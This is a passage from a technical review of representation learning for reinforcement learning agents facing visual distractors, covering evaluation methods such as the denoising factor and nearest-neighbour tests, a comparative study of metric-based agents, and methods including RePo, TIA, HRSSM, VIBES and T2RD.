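The denoising factor also depends on which states the policy visits. Suppose that, under some encoder, differences in noise add 0.2 to the average distance and differences in a walking agent's pose add 0.6. The scores are again 0.2 and 0.8, and the factor is 0.6. If an agent using the same encoder lies on the floor and differences in its pose add only 0.05, the negative score falls to 0.25 and the factor to $0.05/0.45\approx0.11$.

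Luo and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, in which a policy inflates the score by often returning to similar states under varying noise. This may happen because the training data then contain many views of the same pose. So if two methods produce different policies, a difference in their denoising factors may not come from their encoders.

A second problem is that several losses usually train the encoder at once. Isolated metric estimation addresses both problems by giving each run two encoders. An ordinary SAC agent uses one to choose actions and collect data. The metric loss alone trains the other, $\tilde\phi$, on the same data, and $\tilde\phi$ doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. If the metric loss needs a transition model, that model learns from the outputs of $\tilde\phi$, but the model's loss doesn't update $\tilde\phi$. Luo and colleagues then measure the denoising factor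 of $\tilde\phi$ on the observations that the SAC agent visits.

The same setup can train $\tilde\phi$ with self-prediction, reward prediction or the critic's loss, so these objectives can be compared on data from the same kind of agent. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because the target distance depends on SAC's policy. If that policy reacts to the noise, an encoder that reproduces the target correctly gets a lower score. Training $\tilde\phi$ in isolation also removes the feedback between encoder and policy, so the metric loss may behave differently inside a complete agent.

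### Plots, nearest neighbours and probes

Many papers use t-SNE or UMAP to show what an encoder has learned. Both methods plot latent vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. If images of one pose with different backgrounds appear close together, the encoder has probably removed much of the background. But larger distances on these plots are unreliable, and a few chosen images may not be representative. Luo and colleagues note that the patterns may not be statistically significant.

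Freed and colleagues made their plot more informative by controlling both the movement and the background video. They recorded ten movements of a two-jointed arm reaching for a target and rendered each in front of ten videos. Changing the video barely moved the points on the plot, while changing the movement shifted them clearly. This shows that the movement influences the encoding more than the video does, but not which features of the pose the encoder kept.

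Nearest neighbours give a better idea of whether the encoder has dropped the noise. For a given image, Freed and colleagues found the five closest latent states from other episodes and looked at the corresponding images. The arm's position relative to the target usually matched, but sometimes the whole arrangement was rotated. The encoder had merged rotated versions of the same problem, although nobody had designed the test to check for this.

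The Realistic ManiSkill experiments quantified this check by counting how many of the five neighbours shared the original image's scene. If the encoder ignored the background, about 1 in 88 neighbours (1.1%) would match by chance. With DreamerV3, about 41% matched on both tasks.

That is close to the highest figure possible. Each test used 50 episodes and excluded neighbours from the image's own episode. If the simulator picks scenes at random, the chance that none of the other 49 episodes uses the same scene is $(87/88)^{49}\approx57\%$, so only about 43% of images had a possible match. For nearly all of these, DreamerV3's closest neighbours came from the same scene. The encoder may still have represented the pose well, since the actor can give more weight to coordinates that contribute little to the overall distance.

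Shen and colleagues use their paired images for a stricter test. They encode 400 distracted images and their 400 clean counterparts, then check whether each distracted image's encoding is closest to that of its own counterpart. Guessing would succeed once in 400 attempts. Unlike the denoising factor, this test penalises an encoder that keeps only a coarse feature of the pose, because many clean images would then match equally well.

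A linear probe tests directly for retained information. It is a linear map trained to predict a quantity, such as an object's position, from the frozen representation. Accurate predictions show that the information is present, but an encoder that copied the entire image could also allow them, so it is useful to probe for the noise as well. In a separate experiment on real images, Shen and colleagues trained probes to locate both distractors and task-relevant regions. Their encoder made the distractors harder to locate, while accuracy on the task-relevant regions stayed nearly the same.

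Across the three environments, both the retrieval test and the probes for physical quantities had an average correlation of 0.89 with planning success. Some of this correlation is expected, because the comparison pools results with one to eight distractors, and adding distractors tends to lower all three measures. The agents in these experiments also plan by searching for actions that bring the latent state closer to that of a goal image, so any noise in the representation directly distorts the distance they minimise. These tests may correlate less with return for agents like SAC, whose actor network can learn to ignore such noise.

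## Where the gains of metric-based methods come from

Agents with a metric loss usually differ from a plain agent in other ways too, such as having a self-prediction loss or a normalised representation. Any of these differences could explain why such an agent copes better with a video background. Luo and colleagues first planned to extend metric learning to new problems. They changed their plan because results for the same method varied widely between papers, and because researchers seldom checked whether the learned distance had improved returns.

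### Seven agents in one code base

Luo and colleagues compared five metric-based agents with two that have no metric loss, building all seven on SAC. The five are DBC, MICo, SimSR, RAP and DBC-normed, which is DBC with max normalisation. The other two are plain SAC and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC. To keep the comparison focused on the distance, the researchers left out DBC-normed's intrinsic reward and action prediction, and gave SimSR one transition model instead of several.

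The agents were tested on 370 combinations of task and noise. Of these, 200 used exact measurements with Gaussian noise appended, across 20 tasks and ten noise settings. Another 30 used the random projection, which mixes state and noise, on six of those tasks. The remaining 140 used images from 14 tasks. In 84 of them, the test backgrounds were of the same kind as in training, and in 56 they were new. Each combination with images had five runs, and the others had 12. A run's score is its average return at around two million steps.

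With measurements as input, SimSR scored highest on most tasks. Its average over the 20 tasks was 834 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 and 843 when it was 8, while SAC's average fell from 683 to 502. DBC was the weakest agent, averaging 304 at the highest noise level. Adding more noise variables lowered scores only moderately.

### Results with images

The next table gives averages over the 14 image tasks, calculated from Luo and colleagues' per-task scores. Training and testing used the same noise. "Flicker" means every background pixel receives fresh Gaussian noise at every step.

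| Agent | Plain background | Grey video | Coloured video | Flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

Grey video backgrounds, the usual test in work on metric learning, lowered SAC's average by only 3%. The drop was this small partly because of the point-mass task, where SAC averaged 327 with the plain background, with enormous variation between runs, and 884 with the video. Without that task, SAC's average fell by 9%, which is still a small loss for a test of whether an encoder filters out noise.

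Flicker was the hardest setting for most agents. Luo and colleagues found this surprising and left the cause open. It may be because flicker hides small robots. The point mass covers 0.3% of the image, or about 21 pixels, and five of the seven agents scored below 6 on that task. The walker covers 7.4%, and DeepMDP's score for walking fell only from 956 to 936. A good way of filtering noise won't help much if the encoder can't detect the robot.

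DBC did better with flicker than with either kind of video. This fits the theory, in which DBC's metric loss removes fresh noise much faster than noise that persists.

On unseen backgrounds, returns dropped more for coloured videos than for grey ones. SAC lost so little on unseen grey videos that Luo and colleagues question whether this setting needs a metric loss. Every agent struggled with unseen still images, probably because each training run used only one picture. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive throughout.

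### RAP's lead

RAP has the highest average in three of the four columns, but its lead over SAC is largest with the plain background, where there are no distractors to remove. It leads by 126 points there, 121 with flicker and 72 with grey video, and is 27 points behind with coloured video. If its advantage came from filtering out distractors, the lead should grow when they are added.

A single task also contributes a lot to RAP's average. On "reacher easy", in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, RAP scored between 930 and 972 with every background, while no other agent scored above 681 with any background. Without that task, MICo has the highest average on grey video, at 747 against 707 for RAP.

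RAP's published settings make its metric an unlikely source of the lead. Its latent distance is

$$\delta(z_1,z_2)=\frac{\|z_1\|^2+\|z_2\|^2}{2}+\beta\,\theta(z_1,z_2),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\beta$ is 0.000001. Take the vector $(3,4)$, which has length 5. Its distance from itself is 25. Its distance from the opposite vector, $(-3,-4)$, is about 25.000003. The metric loss is therefore almost the same whether two representations are identical or opposite, and gives the encoder almost no reason to bring two views of a pose together.

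The same settings multiply RAP's reward-prediction and self-prediction losses by 0.0001, which leaves it close to plain SAC with an extra loss on the lengths of the latent vectors. RAP's latent vector has 100 entries, while most of the other agents have 50, and its learning rates are half as large. These ordinary choices could explain much of its lead on images, and running SAC with the same settings would test this. RAP had no such lead on measurements, where it averaged 469 at the highest noise level, below SAC's 502.

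### Layer normalisation and self-prediction

SimSR's success in the measurement tasks needs a different explanation. Nearly all the agents' encoders ended with layer normalisation in the image tasks, but most had no normalisation in the measurement tasks, where SimSR scaled its vectors to length 1. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation to the encoder's output in all seven agents and repeated six tasks at the highest noise level. One was "finger turn hard", in which a robot finger must rotate an object to a target position.

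| Agent | Finger turn hard, without | Finger turn hard, with | Six-task average, without | Six-task average, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 178 | 496 | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 168 | 926 | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 98 | 96 | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 415 | 473 | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 207 | 335 | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 111 | 201 | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 885 | 917 | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average score and brought it level with SimSR, although DeepMDP has no metric loss. Neither normalisation nor DeepMDP's objective was enough by itself. Without normalisation, DeepMDP scored lower than plain SAC, and SAC with normalisation scored 244 points lower than DeepMDP with normalisation.

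In slides for the talk *Understanding Effectiveness of Learning Behavioral Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues suggest that normalisation may keep the representation and gradients at a stable size. This would help any loss whose target depends on the encoder's outputs, including the critic's loss. They also report that removing layer normalisation from the image encoders substantially lowered every agent's performance.

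Comparing DeepMDP with DBC comes closest to measuring the effect of a metric loss alone, because in this code base DBC uses the same reward and transition models as DeepMDP and adds a metric loss. With layer normalisation in both, DeepMDP averages 790 and DBC averages 312. Part of this gap may arise because DBC uses different distance formulas for current and next latent states, which can push two views of a state apart. But DBC-normed, which uses the same formula for both, still averages only 570.

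Luo and colleagues then tested how much SimSR depends on self-prediction. The metric loss in the full version needs a transition model to sample next latent states, so they switched to the basic version, which encodes stored next observations. They also stopped the self-prediction loss from training the encoder. Performance fell, and they concluded that self-prediction was crucial to SimSR's success with noisy measurements. Other refinements mattered less. For instance, adding a Huber loss and a target network to DBC-normed improved it only modestly.

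With the random projection, every agent's score dropped considerably as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation. DeepMDP and SimSR held up best. Both have a full-strength self-prediction loss, but only SimSR has a metric loss.

### One loss at a time

Luo and colleagues also used isolated metric estimation on the six tasks to see how each loss affected the encoder. They trained the separate encoder with different losses on data from a SAC agent and compared the denoising factors.

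Metric losses alone removed some of the noise, but generally less than self-prediction alone. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference. Layer normalisation improved the self-predicting encoders greatly but the metric-trained ones only modestly. Training the encoder with both a metric loss and self-prediction generally gave a denoising factor no higher than self-prediction alone.

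This is the strongest evidence against the usual explanation of why metric-based agents ignore distractors. The encoders learned from the same kind of data, so a better policy could not account for the differences. If the metric loss filtered out something that self-prediction missed, combining the two should have produced a higher score.

However, the noise in these tests was independent across time steps, which suits self-prediction. The self-prediction loss penalises an encoder for representing unpredictable noise, but not for representing a familiar video, which is predictable.

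The image scores suggest that this difference matters. SAC and DeepMDP both use layer normalisation in the image experiments, so they differ mainly in DeepMDP's two prediction losses. DeepMDP scores 24 points higher than SAC with the plain background and 7 higher with grey video, but 85 lower with coloured video. The two agents without self-prediction, MICo and SAC, have the highest averages on coloured video. This order is uncertain because there are five runs per task and the results differ widely between runs. Even so, self-prediction doesn't show the large benefit with coloured video that it shows with noisy measurements.

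### An earlier warning

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, had already questioned whether a metric loss was necessary. They trained SAC on six control tasks in front of driving videos, adding only reward prediction and self-prediction:

$$J=\big(\phi(x')-\hat P(\phi(x),a)\big)^2+\big(r-\hat R(\hat P(\phi(x),a))\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat P$ predicts the next latent state, and $\hat R$ predicts the reward from that prediction. The two losses have equal weight. On average, this agent did better than DBC, and its scores were only slightly lower with the videos than without them.

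Tomar and colleagues describe this as a comparison with and without the metric, because DBC also predicts rewards and next latent states. But they took DBC's scores from its original paper, and their transition model outputs a single prediction, while DBC's outputs a probability distribution. These differences in design or code could explain part of the gap. Luo and colleagues compared the methods in a shared code base, which removes much of this doubt, and DBC still came last.

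The two studies differ on which prediction loss matters more. Tomar and colleagues found that removing reward prediction made performance collapse, while removing self-prediction lowered it only slightly on most tasks. In Luo and colleagues' isolated tests, self-prediction did nearly as well without reward prediction as with it.

The type of noise may explain much of this. Predicting the next latent state does little to make an encoder discard a predictable video, whereas predicting the reward at least requires it to keep some information about the robot. The design of the losses matters too. In Tomar and colleagues' agent, the reward error passes through $\hat P$, so it still trains the transition model after the self-prediction loss is removed. Their formula for the self-prediction loss also doesn't hold $\phi(x')$ fixed, so the encoder can reduce that loss by making all its outputs alike.

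Reward prediction can also discard too much. Replacing the small reward network with a linear map lowered performance significantly. Tomar and colleagues suggest that a linear map pushes the encoder to keep only what predicts the reward. When a robot runs, the reward may depend only on the motion of its centre of mass, but choosing the next action requires knowing the position and speed of every joint.

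They found a similar problem with the evidence for data augmentation. Random cropping had worked well against video backgrounds, but the robot was always in the centre of the image, so cropping removed only background. When they made the robot smaller in the frame, the average normalised score on two tasks fell from 0.34 to 0.23, the same as with random flipping. The uncertainty was large, about ±0.1, but part of the apparent benefit of cropping seems to have come from the camera being centred on the robot.

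### The case for metric losses

MICo is the best evidence for metric learning. It adds no prediction losses to SAC, and its average is higher than SAC's in all four columns of the image table, by 29 to 55 points. With coloured video, though, about nine tenths of its lead comes from the pendulum swing-up task, where MICo scored 710 and SAC 81. MICo's 95% confidence interval on that task extends 430 points either way, so it would take more runs to show whether the advantage is real.

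Some of the metric-based agents may also have been at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took most settings from each method's public code, which its developers had tuned for images with plain or grey backgrounds, and used largely the same settings for measurements. They also changed MICo's network size and left out the step in its code that multiplies rewards by 0.1. That step makes every target distance ten times smaller, so without it the study tested a noticeably different metric loss from the published one. These choices make the comparison more uniform but leave unknown how well each method could do with its own tuning.

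The study tested only continuous control tasks, many of them locomotion, with SAC as the base algorithm, which also limits its conclusions. It left out DBC-normed's intrinsic reward and action prediction, which help most when rewards are rare.

None of the five methods learns the original bisimulation metric, the only one that is always zero between observations of the same state. The results are therefore stronger evidence against current approximations than against the idea of merging observations with the same consequences. Reward prediction and self-prediction also use that idea, and *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) explicitly argues that its training losses together approximate a bisimulation metric.

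A learned distance may also be useful for more than training an encoder. *SAVGO* (Orfanoudakis and Vergara, 2026) uses similarity to improve the policy directly. Its encoder maps state-action pairs with similar estimated values to vectors that point in similar directions. For each state, the agent compares several possible actions and uses these similarities to shift its policy towards the more valuable ones. The method was tested on standard control tasks, so the results provide little evidence about distractors, but it uses the distance for something that self-prediction doesn't do.

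Newer metric-based methods may also do better. The adaptive latent distance of Roh and colleagues and the variational bisimulation method of Freed and colleagues both appeared in 2026, after the study. Freed and colleagues tested their method on unseen background videos. To show that the distance itself causes a gain, researchers would need to compare each method with a version that has the same encoder, normalisation and prediction losses but no metric loss.

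## Learning task-relevant states without an explicit distance

Reward prediction and self-prediction train an encoder without measuring distances between observations. In Luo and colleagues' isolated tests, self-prediction removed more noise than metric losses did. But neither reward prediction nor self-prediction requires the encoder to discard everything irrelevant, so methods that don't use a distance need another way to remove noise.

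### Sufficient and minimal representations

A representation is sufficient if, given the latent state and the action, the rest of the agent's history does not help predict the reward or the next latent state. A sufficient representation is minimal if it merges as many observations as possible.

In the park example, an encoder that outputs only the agent's position on the path is both sufficient and minimal. An encoder that also outputs whether a certain duck is in view is still sufficient, as long as the duck's next appearance depends only on whether it is there now. If all 20 background elements behave this way, independently of one another, the encoder can keep any subset of them. There are therefore $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ sufficient encoders, and only one of them is minimal.

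In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) point out that even an encoder that outputs the whole image is valid under DeepMDP's objective. They make the same objection to bisimulation. The objection holds for bisimulation relations in general, but not for an encoder that reproduces the bisimulation metric exactly, because that encoder must give all views of a state the same representation.

### Giving the noise its own model

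Most methods of this kind modify Dreamer. At each step, Dreamer's world model computes two distributions over the latent state. The prior uses only the previous latent state and the action, and the posterior also uses the new image. Training makes the two distributions similar, so the agent can use the prior to imagine future states and rewards and improve its policy on them. A decoder also reconstructs each image, including the background, from the latent state.

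Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, kept the decoder but gave the background somewhere else to go. Their method, TIA, trains a task model with latent state $s^+$ and a distractor model with latent state $s^-$. Each draws an image, and a learned mask $M$ combines the two:

$$\hat o=\hat o^{+}\odot M+\hat o^{-}\odot(1-M).$$

If $M$ is 1 on the robot's pixels and 0 elsewhere, the task model only has to draw the robot. TIA trains $s^+$ to predict the reward so that the task model, and not the distractor model, draws the robot. It also trains a small network to predict the reward from $s^-$, and trains the distractor model to make that network fail. The distractor model must also reconstruct the entire image by itself, because otherwise it could encode nothing while the task model drew everything. The policy receives only $s^+$.

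Rebuilding the entire image works as intended when distractors fill most of it. *AD3* (2024) explains that when the distractors are shifted copies of the agent, the relevant and irrelevant parts cover similar areas, and the two models can swap roles unless the loss weights are carefully tuned. The distractor model also receives the agent's actions, which makes a swap easier.

Denoised MDP, by Wang and colleagues, also takes into account what the agent can control. On their project page, they describe a case in which Denoised MDP identified every noise factor while TIA removed none. But both methods reconstruct pixels, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests with video backgrounds, both succeeded only occasionally and their results varied widely between runs. Freed and colleagues add that both methods fix the form of the split between task and distractor in advance, and cannot correct it if, for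 example, the two share a common cause.

### Limiting the information in the latent state

Zhu and colleagues' own method, RePo, drops the decoder and limits how much the latent states can reveal about the images:

$$\max\; I(z_{1:T};\,r_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T})\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(z_{1:T};\,o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T})<\epsilon.$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $o$ the image, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computing these terms for images is intractable, so RePo replaces them with bounds. It maximises

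$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\log q(r_t\mid z_t)\Big]-\beta\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{posterior}_t\,\|\,\text{prior}_t)\Big]-\epsilon\Big).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new image changes the model's prediction of the latent state. The penalty weight $\beta$ rises when the total divergence exceeds the budget $\epsilon$ and falls when the total is below it.

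Zhu and colleagues argue that this removes distractors because the prior cannot predict them. That argument applies better to flicker than to a familiar video. Suppose the latent state records which of 1,000 frames is in the background, which takes $\ln 1{,}000\approx6.9$ nats of information. If the frames appear in random order, every image adds 6.9 nats. If they play in order and the prior has learned the clip, only the first image adds information, so the average over 50 steps is 0.14 nats per step. Even this small amount favours dropping the video, since it doesn't help to predict rewards, but only while the information budget is tight.

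RePo learned faster and scored higher than Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDP, DeepMDP and DBC on six control tasks with video backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none.

The results depended strongly on $\epsilon$. RePo's encoder also did not transfer from plain backgrounds to videos on its own, so Zhu and colleagues adapted it using ten recordings that showed the same movements in both settings. It then regained nearly full performance within 50,000 steps.

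### Hiding parts of the image

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* introduces HRSSM, which adds masking and a metric loss to DreamerV3 and removes the decoder. During training, it cuts each image sequence into blocks of 10 by 10 pixels and 4 frames and hides half of them at random. One branch of the model encodes the masked sequence and another encodes the full one. Only the masked branch learns from the losses, and the other is a slowly updated copy of it. The total loss is

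$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}+\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}.$$

The dynamics loss $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ brings the prior and posterior together, as in Dreamer. $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between the masked and full latent vectors, and $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ trains the model to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. $\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$ is a metric loss like SimSR's, with cosine distance. It compares the full view of one observation with the masked view of another.

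The argument for combining masking with a metric is that each compensates for a weakness of the other. A random mask can hide something the task depends on, but the metric loss keeps the representation sensitive to rewards. When the dynamics model is imperfect, however, the metric loss may leave noise in the representation.

A numerical example in the paper is meant to show this last point. Two vectors satisfy the metric equation to within 0.01, although two of the five entries in each are noise. But the example uses cosine similarity, while the method uses cosine distance, which gives an error of about 0.06. The noise entries are also the same in both vectors, so the example doesn't cover the case of two views of one state with different noise.

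It is also unclear why masking should favour the robot over the background. An image with half its blocks missing still shows which video is playing, so masking probably removes fine detail more readily than it hides which background is present. It can also hide a thin object such as the pole in cartpole swing-up, which may be why HRSSM did slightly worse than DeepMDP and RePo on that task with video backgrounds.

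HRSSM did better than most other methods on the remaining video tasks, and removing either component lowered its scores. But the test that removed masking also removed the second branch, so it doesn't show the effect of masking alone.

### An adversary that tests for sufficiency

VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, trains a world model for sufficiency without a decoder, a mask or a distance. The name stands for Variational Inference for Bisimulation-based Encoded States. It has four parts:

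- The encoder takes all images and actions so far and outputs 50 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1. Adding Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 to each number gives the latent state $\tilde s_t$.
- The dynamics model predicts $\tilde s_t$ from the previous latent state and action.
- The reward model predicts the reward from $\tilde s_t$ and the current action.
- The adversary also predicts $\tilde s_t$, but from the full history of earlier images, actions and latent states.

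The encoder, dynamics model and reward model together maximise

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\sum_t\big[\log D_t-\log A_t+\log R_t\big].$$

Here $D_t$ and $A_t$ are the probability densities that the dynamics model and the best possible adversary give to the latent state that actually occurs, and $R_t$ is the density that the reward model gives to the actual reward. The first two terms compare the dynamics model with the adversary. Suppose the latent state records that the walker's left leg is in front, but not whether the leg is swinging forwards or backwards. For simplicity, suppose also that only two next latent states are possible, and that the dynamics model gives each a probability of 0.5. The adversary can infer the direction of the swing from earlier images and gives the correct state a probability of 0.99, so the difference between the two logarithms is $\ln 0.5-\ln 0.99\approx-0.68$. If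 the encoder also records the direction of the swing, the dynamics model can match the adversary, and the difference rises to 0, its highest possible average.

A background video has no such effect. If the encoder drops the video, neither network has to predict it. If the encoder keeps a familiar clip, both networks can predict the next frame. If it keeps random flicker, both do equally badly and their errors cancel. The difference is about 0 in all three cases, so it doesn't train the encoder to discard noise. VIBES's objective therefore tolerates even more noise than ordinary self-prediction, which penalises flicker.

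Training alternates between updating the model with the adversary frozen and updating the adversary. Freed and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient if the adversary is at its optimum, and they keep the adversary close to that optimum by giving it a higher learning rate than the encoder. In a test on the cheetah, the adversary's advantage over the dynamics model shrank about fifteenfold during training but never disappeared. The code gives each of the first two terms a weight of 0.01 and reward prediction a weight of 1, so the reward has far more influence than one would expect from the equation.

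### What the theorems guarantee

The first result assumes an ideal case in which the networks can predict rewards and next latent states as well as the full history allows, and the data cover all histories and actions. Every global optimum of $\mathcal L$ then groups histories according to a bisimulation relation. This need not be the largest such relation, so an encoder that keeps every distractor can also be optimal.

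VIBES itself does not meet the conditions. Gaussian noise can turn any latent vector into any other, even if rarely, so a latent vector never identifies its history with certainty. Freed and colleagues prove that this makes exact sufficiency impossible unless the reward is the same for all histories.

A second theorem covers the method as implemented, assuming an optimal adversary:

$$\mathcal L=C-\Delta-M.$$

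Here $C$ is a constant, $\Delta$ is the information about rewards and next latent states that is in the history but not in the latent state, and $M$ measures the errors of the dynamics and reward models. Raising $\mathcal L$ therefore reduces missing information and prediction errors. The theorem doesn't bound how much return the agent loses because of the information still missing, and it doesn't imply that the encoder discards distractors.

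### How much fits through the bottleneck

Freed and colleagues attribute the discarding to the encoder's fixed length and fixed noise, and acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover it. The noise makes nearby vectors hard to tell apart. If two vectors are 0.02 apart before the noise, even the best guess about which one produced a given latent state is wrong about one time in six.

The standard formula for a channel with Gaussian noise gives an upper limit on the information in each latent state:

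$$50\times\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{1/50}{0.01^2}\Big)\approx191\text{ bits}.$$

That is too little for a detailed copy of the background but enough for a label. Recording all 20 background elements in the park takes only 20 bits, and naming one of 88 indoor scenes takes 6.5.

The fixed length may matter more than the total capacity. Suppose the encoder uses some of its 50 numbers for the background and the rest for the robot's pose, and the background accounts for 36% of the squared length. The pose numbers then have a combined length of $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ instead of 1. All differences between poses shrink by a fifth while the noise stays the same, so reward predictions become less precise. Dropping the background restores the lost precision. This explanation is plausible, but all the reported ablations keep the bottleneck, so none measures its effect.

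### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in the easy setting with moving backgrounds, colours and camera. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps with four videos and was evaluated with four others. The table shows average returns over five runs, except for CoRe, a contrastive world model from 2021, whose scores come from earlier work with ten runs. The last column, calculated from the per-task scores, leaves out reacher easy, where the agent must reach a target it cannot move.

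| Method | Six tasks | Without reacher easy |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 655 |
| VIBES without adversary | 606 | 542 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 599 |
| CoRe | 586 | 635 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 | 428 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 266 |
| DBC | 68 | 64 |

VIBES has the highest average, and its lead over every other method is statistically significant. But more than half of its lead over HRSSM comes from reacher easy, the only task where the two differ significantly. Without that task, CoRe's average is within 20 points of VIBES's, and on walker walk CoRe scored 744 and VIBES 574.

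The ablations show where the 424-point gap between DreamerV3 and VIBES comes from. "VIBES with reconstruction", which has the same architecture as VIBES but learns by reconstructing images, scores 140 points more than DreamerV3. The largest gain, 189 points, comes from replacing reconstruction with prediction of the next latent state, in a model that also predicts rewards and has a bottleneck. The adversary adds the remaining 95 points.

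The adversary helped most on ball in cup, where it raised the score from 593 to 844. Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary helps when the current image doesn't show the full state, for instance because the moving background obscures the robot. Earlier images may contain the missing information, and the adversary pushes the encoder to retain it.

Reconstruction did worse than VIBES on some tasks, but it scored higher on the walker's walk task, with 639, and came within 20 points of VIBES on cheetah run. Freed and colleagues leave the reason open.

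VIBES was also tested on a simulated swimmer with 100 links, where the input is 401 measurements instead of images. Over four runs, it learned faster and scored higher than DreamerV3 and the reconstruction version. This shows that the method doesn't depend on image-specific steps such as HRSSM's masking, but the task had no added distractors.

### What a larger reconstruction model can do

On Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of still indoor scenes, reconstruction did much better. The table gives returns averaged over six runs, after about 100,000 training updates. HRSSM's scores come from its own paper.

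| Model | Learned parameters | Lift cube | Turn faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 |

The large DreamerV3 has the higher average on both tasks, but neither difference from VIBES is statistically significant ($p=0.25$ and $p=0.11$). With six runs per method, the lack of significance doesn't show that the two are equally good. DreamerV3 also had the advantage of three times the parameters and about 203,000 steps of experience, against 100,000 for VIBES.

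DreamerV3 and VIBES reached similar returns with very different representations. In the nearest-neighbour test, about 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours shared the original image's scene, compared with 8% for VIBES on the cube task and 6% on the faucet task. Chance would give 1.1%, so VIBES had discarded most of the background but not all of it.

A larger model can apparently represent both the background and the task-relevant state. Increasing DreamerV3 from 0.7 to 10.5 million parameters raised its score on the faucet task eightfold. Fu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2021, when they trained Dreamer at half, normal and double size on cheetah run. Model size hardly affected returns when the background was plain. Returns were much lower with a complex background, but they rose with each increase in size.

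*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) shows the mechanism in a small linear system. Each 20-number observation mixes a four-dimensional signal with a four-dimensional distractor. When the distractor is strong, an autoencoder with four latent numbers learns the distractor, because it accounts for most of the variation. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, puts the distractor in the first four components and the signal in the next four. An autoencoder with eight latent numbers would therefore keep both.

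Nothing then indicates which numbers are signal. Potapov and colleagues added a gate that selects the four most predictable numbers, and the gate recovered the signal better than the predictive methods they compared it with. But it had trouble when they turned the distractor off, because a constant zero is also easy to predict. A familiar video would cause the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the actor and critic can instead use the reward to learn which numbers matter.

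Using a larger model did not make reconstruction work well on the Distracting Control Suite, where a DreamerV3 of about the same size scored only 277. In that suite, the backgrounds move, the camera and colours change, and the evaluation videos do not appear in training. Realistic ManiSkill reuses its training scenes for evaluation, so a model that memorises them can succeed. The evidence supports reconstruction with a larger model when backgrounds are familiar and static, but does not establish how much additional parameters would help with unfamiliar, moving backgrounds.

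Earlier comparisons on Realistic ManiSkill made reconstruction look much weaker. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* reports scores on the faucet task of 278 for HRSSM and 138 for DreamerV3, using an unofficial version of the DreamerV3 code. The official version scored 851, which reverses the ranking, although some of the gap between the two DreamerV3 versions may come from the official version's additional experience.

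Keeping the background also helps when the task changes. VIBES learns what matters for one reward, so a new reward may require a new representation. Freed and colleagues contrast this with DreamerV4, which uses a much larger model and dataset to learn a general representation from unlabelled video.

### Learning from altered backgrounds

An encoder can also learn to discard the background by training on the same state with two appearances. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* introduces T2RD, which trains on a plain background and creates the second appearance by either blending each image with a photograph of another scene or passing it through a random filter that changes colours and textures.

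The encoder produces 100 numbers for content, $\mu$, and 100 for style, $\varepsilon$, and SAC receives only the content. With a prime for the altered image, three losses train the split:

$$\|\mu'_t-\mu_t\|^2,\qquad \|z_t-d(\mu'_t,\varepsilon_t)\|^2,\qquad \|\mu_{t+1}-P(\mu'_t,a_t)\|^2.$$

The first makes the content the same for the original and altered images. The second rebuilds the original image's full latent vector $z_t$ from the altered image's content and the original's style, so the style has to hold whatever the content leaves out. The third predicts the next content from the current content and the action.

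T2RD had the best average over five runs in 9 of 15 test settings on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. On the walker's walk task with the hardest videos, it scored 444, far below the 739 scored by SGQN, a method that finds the pixels most relevant to the critic.

Much of T2RD's success comes from the altered images. On finger spin with the hardest videos, it scored 833 with both kinds of alteration, 464 with blending alone and 227 with filters alone. Using both kinds also raised the score of an older method, SVEA, from 335 to 650. SGQN scored 822 without them, so T2RD's lead on this task is negligible. On cartpole swing-up, T2RD scored 725 and SGQN scored 596 with the same alterations, which is better evidence that the split itself helps.

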